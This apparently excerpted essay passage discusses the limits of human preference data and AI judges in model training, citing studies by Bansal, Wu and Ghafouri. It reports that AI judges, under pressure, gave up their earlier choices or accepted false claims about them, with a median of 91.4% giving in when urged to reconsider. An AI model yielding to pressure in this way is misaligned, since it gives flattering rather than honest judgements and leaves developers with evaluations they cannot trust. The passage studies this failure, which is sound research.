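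A test can show that a program works without relying on anyone's preferences, although someone has to decide what to test. No similar test can determine how blunt a chatbot should be with a grieving user, or when a question about reactors becomes too dangerous to answer. If verifiable rewards take over the clear-cut cases, annotators will mostly be left with judgements like these, where they are least likely to have settled preferences.

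Replacing annotators with AI judges brings similar problems. In Bansal and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings disagreed with its choices 59.4% of the time, about as often as people's did. Wu tested fifteen AI judges, all older than today's leading models, by telling each one that it had chosen the reply it had in fact rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, but some of these relied on their own written reasons, which were still in the conversation. When Wu had the judges give only a choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. When Wu stated a judge's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, the thirteen models with usable data gave in at a median rate of 91.4%.

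Developers also validate AI judges by comparing them with human judges. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that if the human answers are non-attitudes, an AI judge's close agreement with them is worthless. They raise a similar doubt about training models on written principles. People may endorse a principle they have never seriously considered, and their support may differ between "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". They suggest testing this by showing people equivalent principles in different words.
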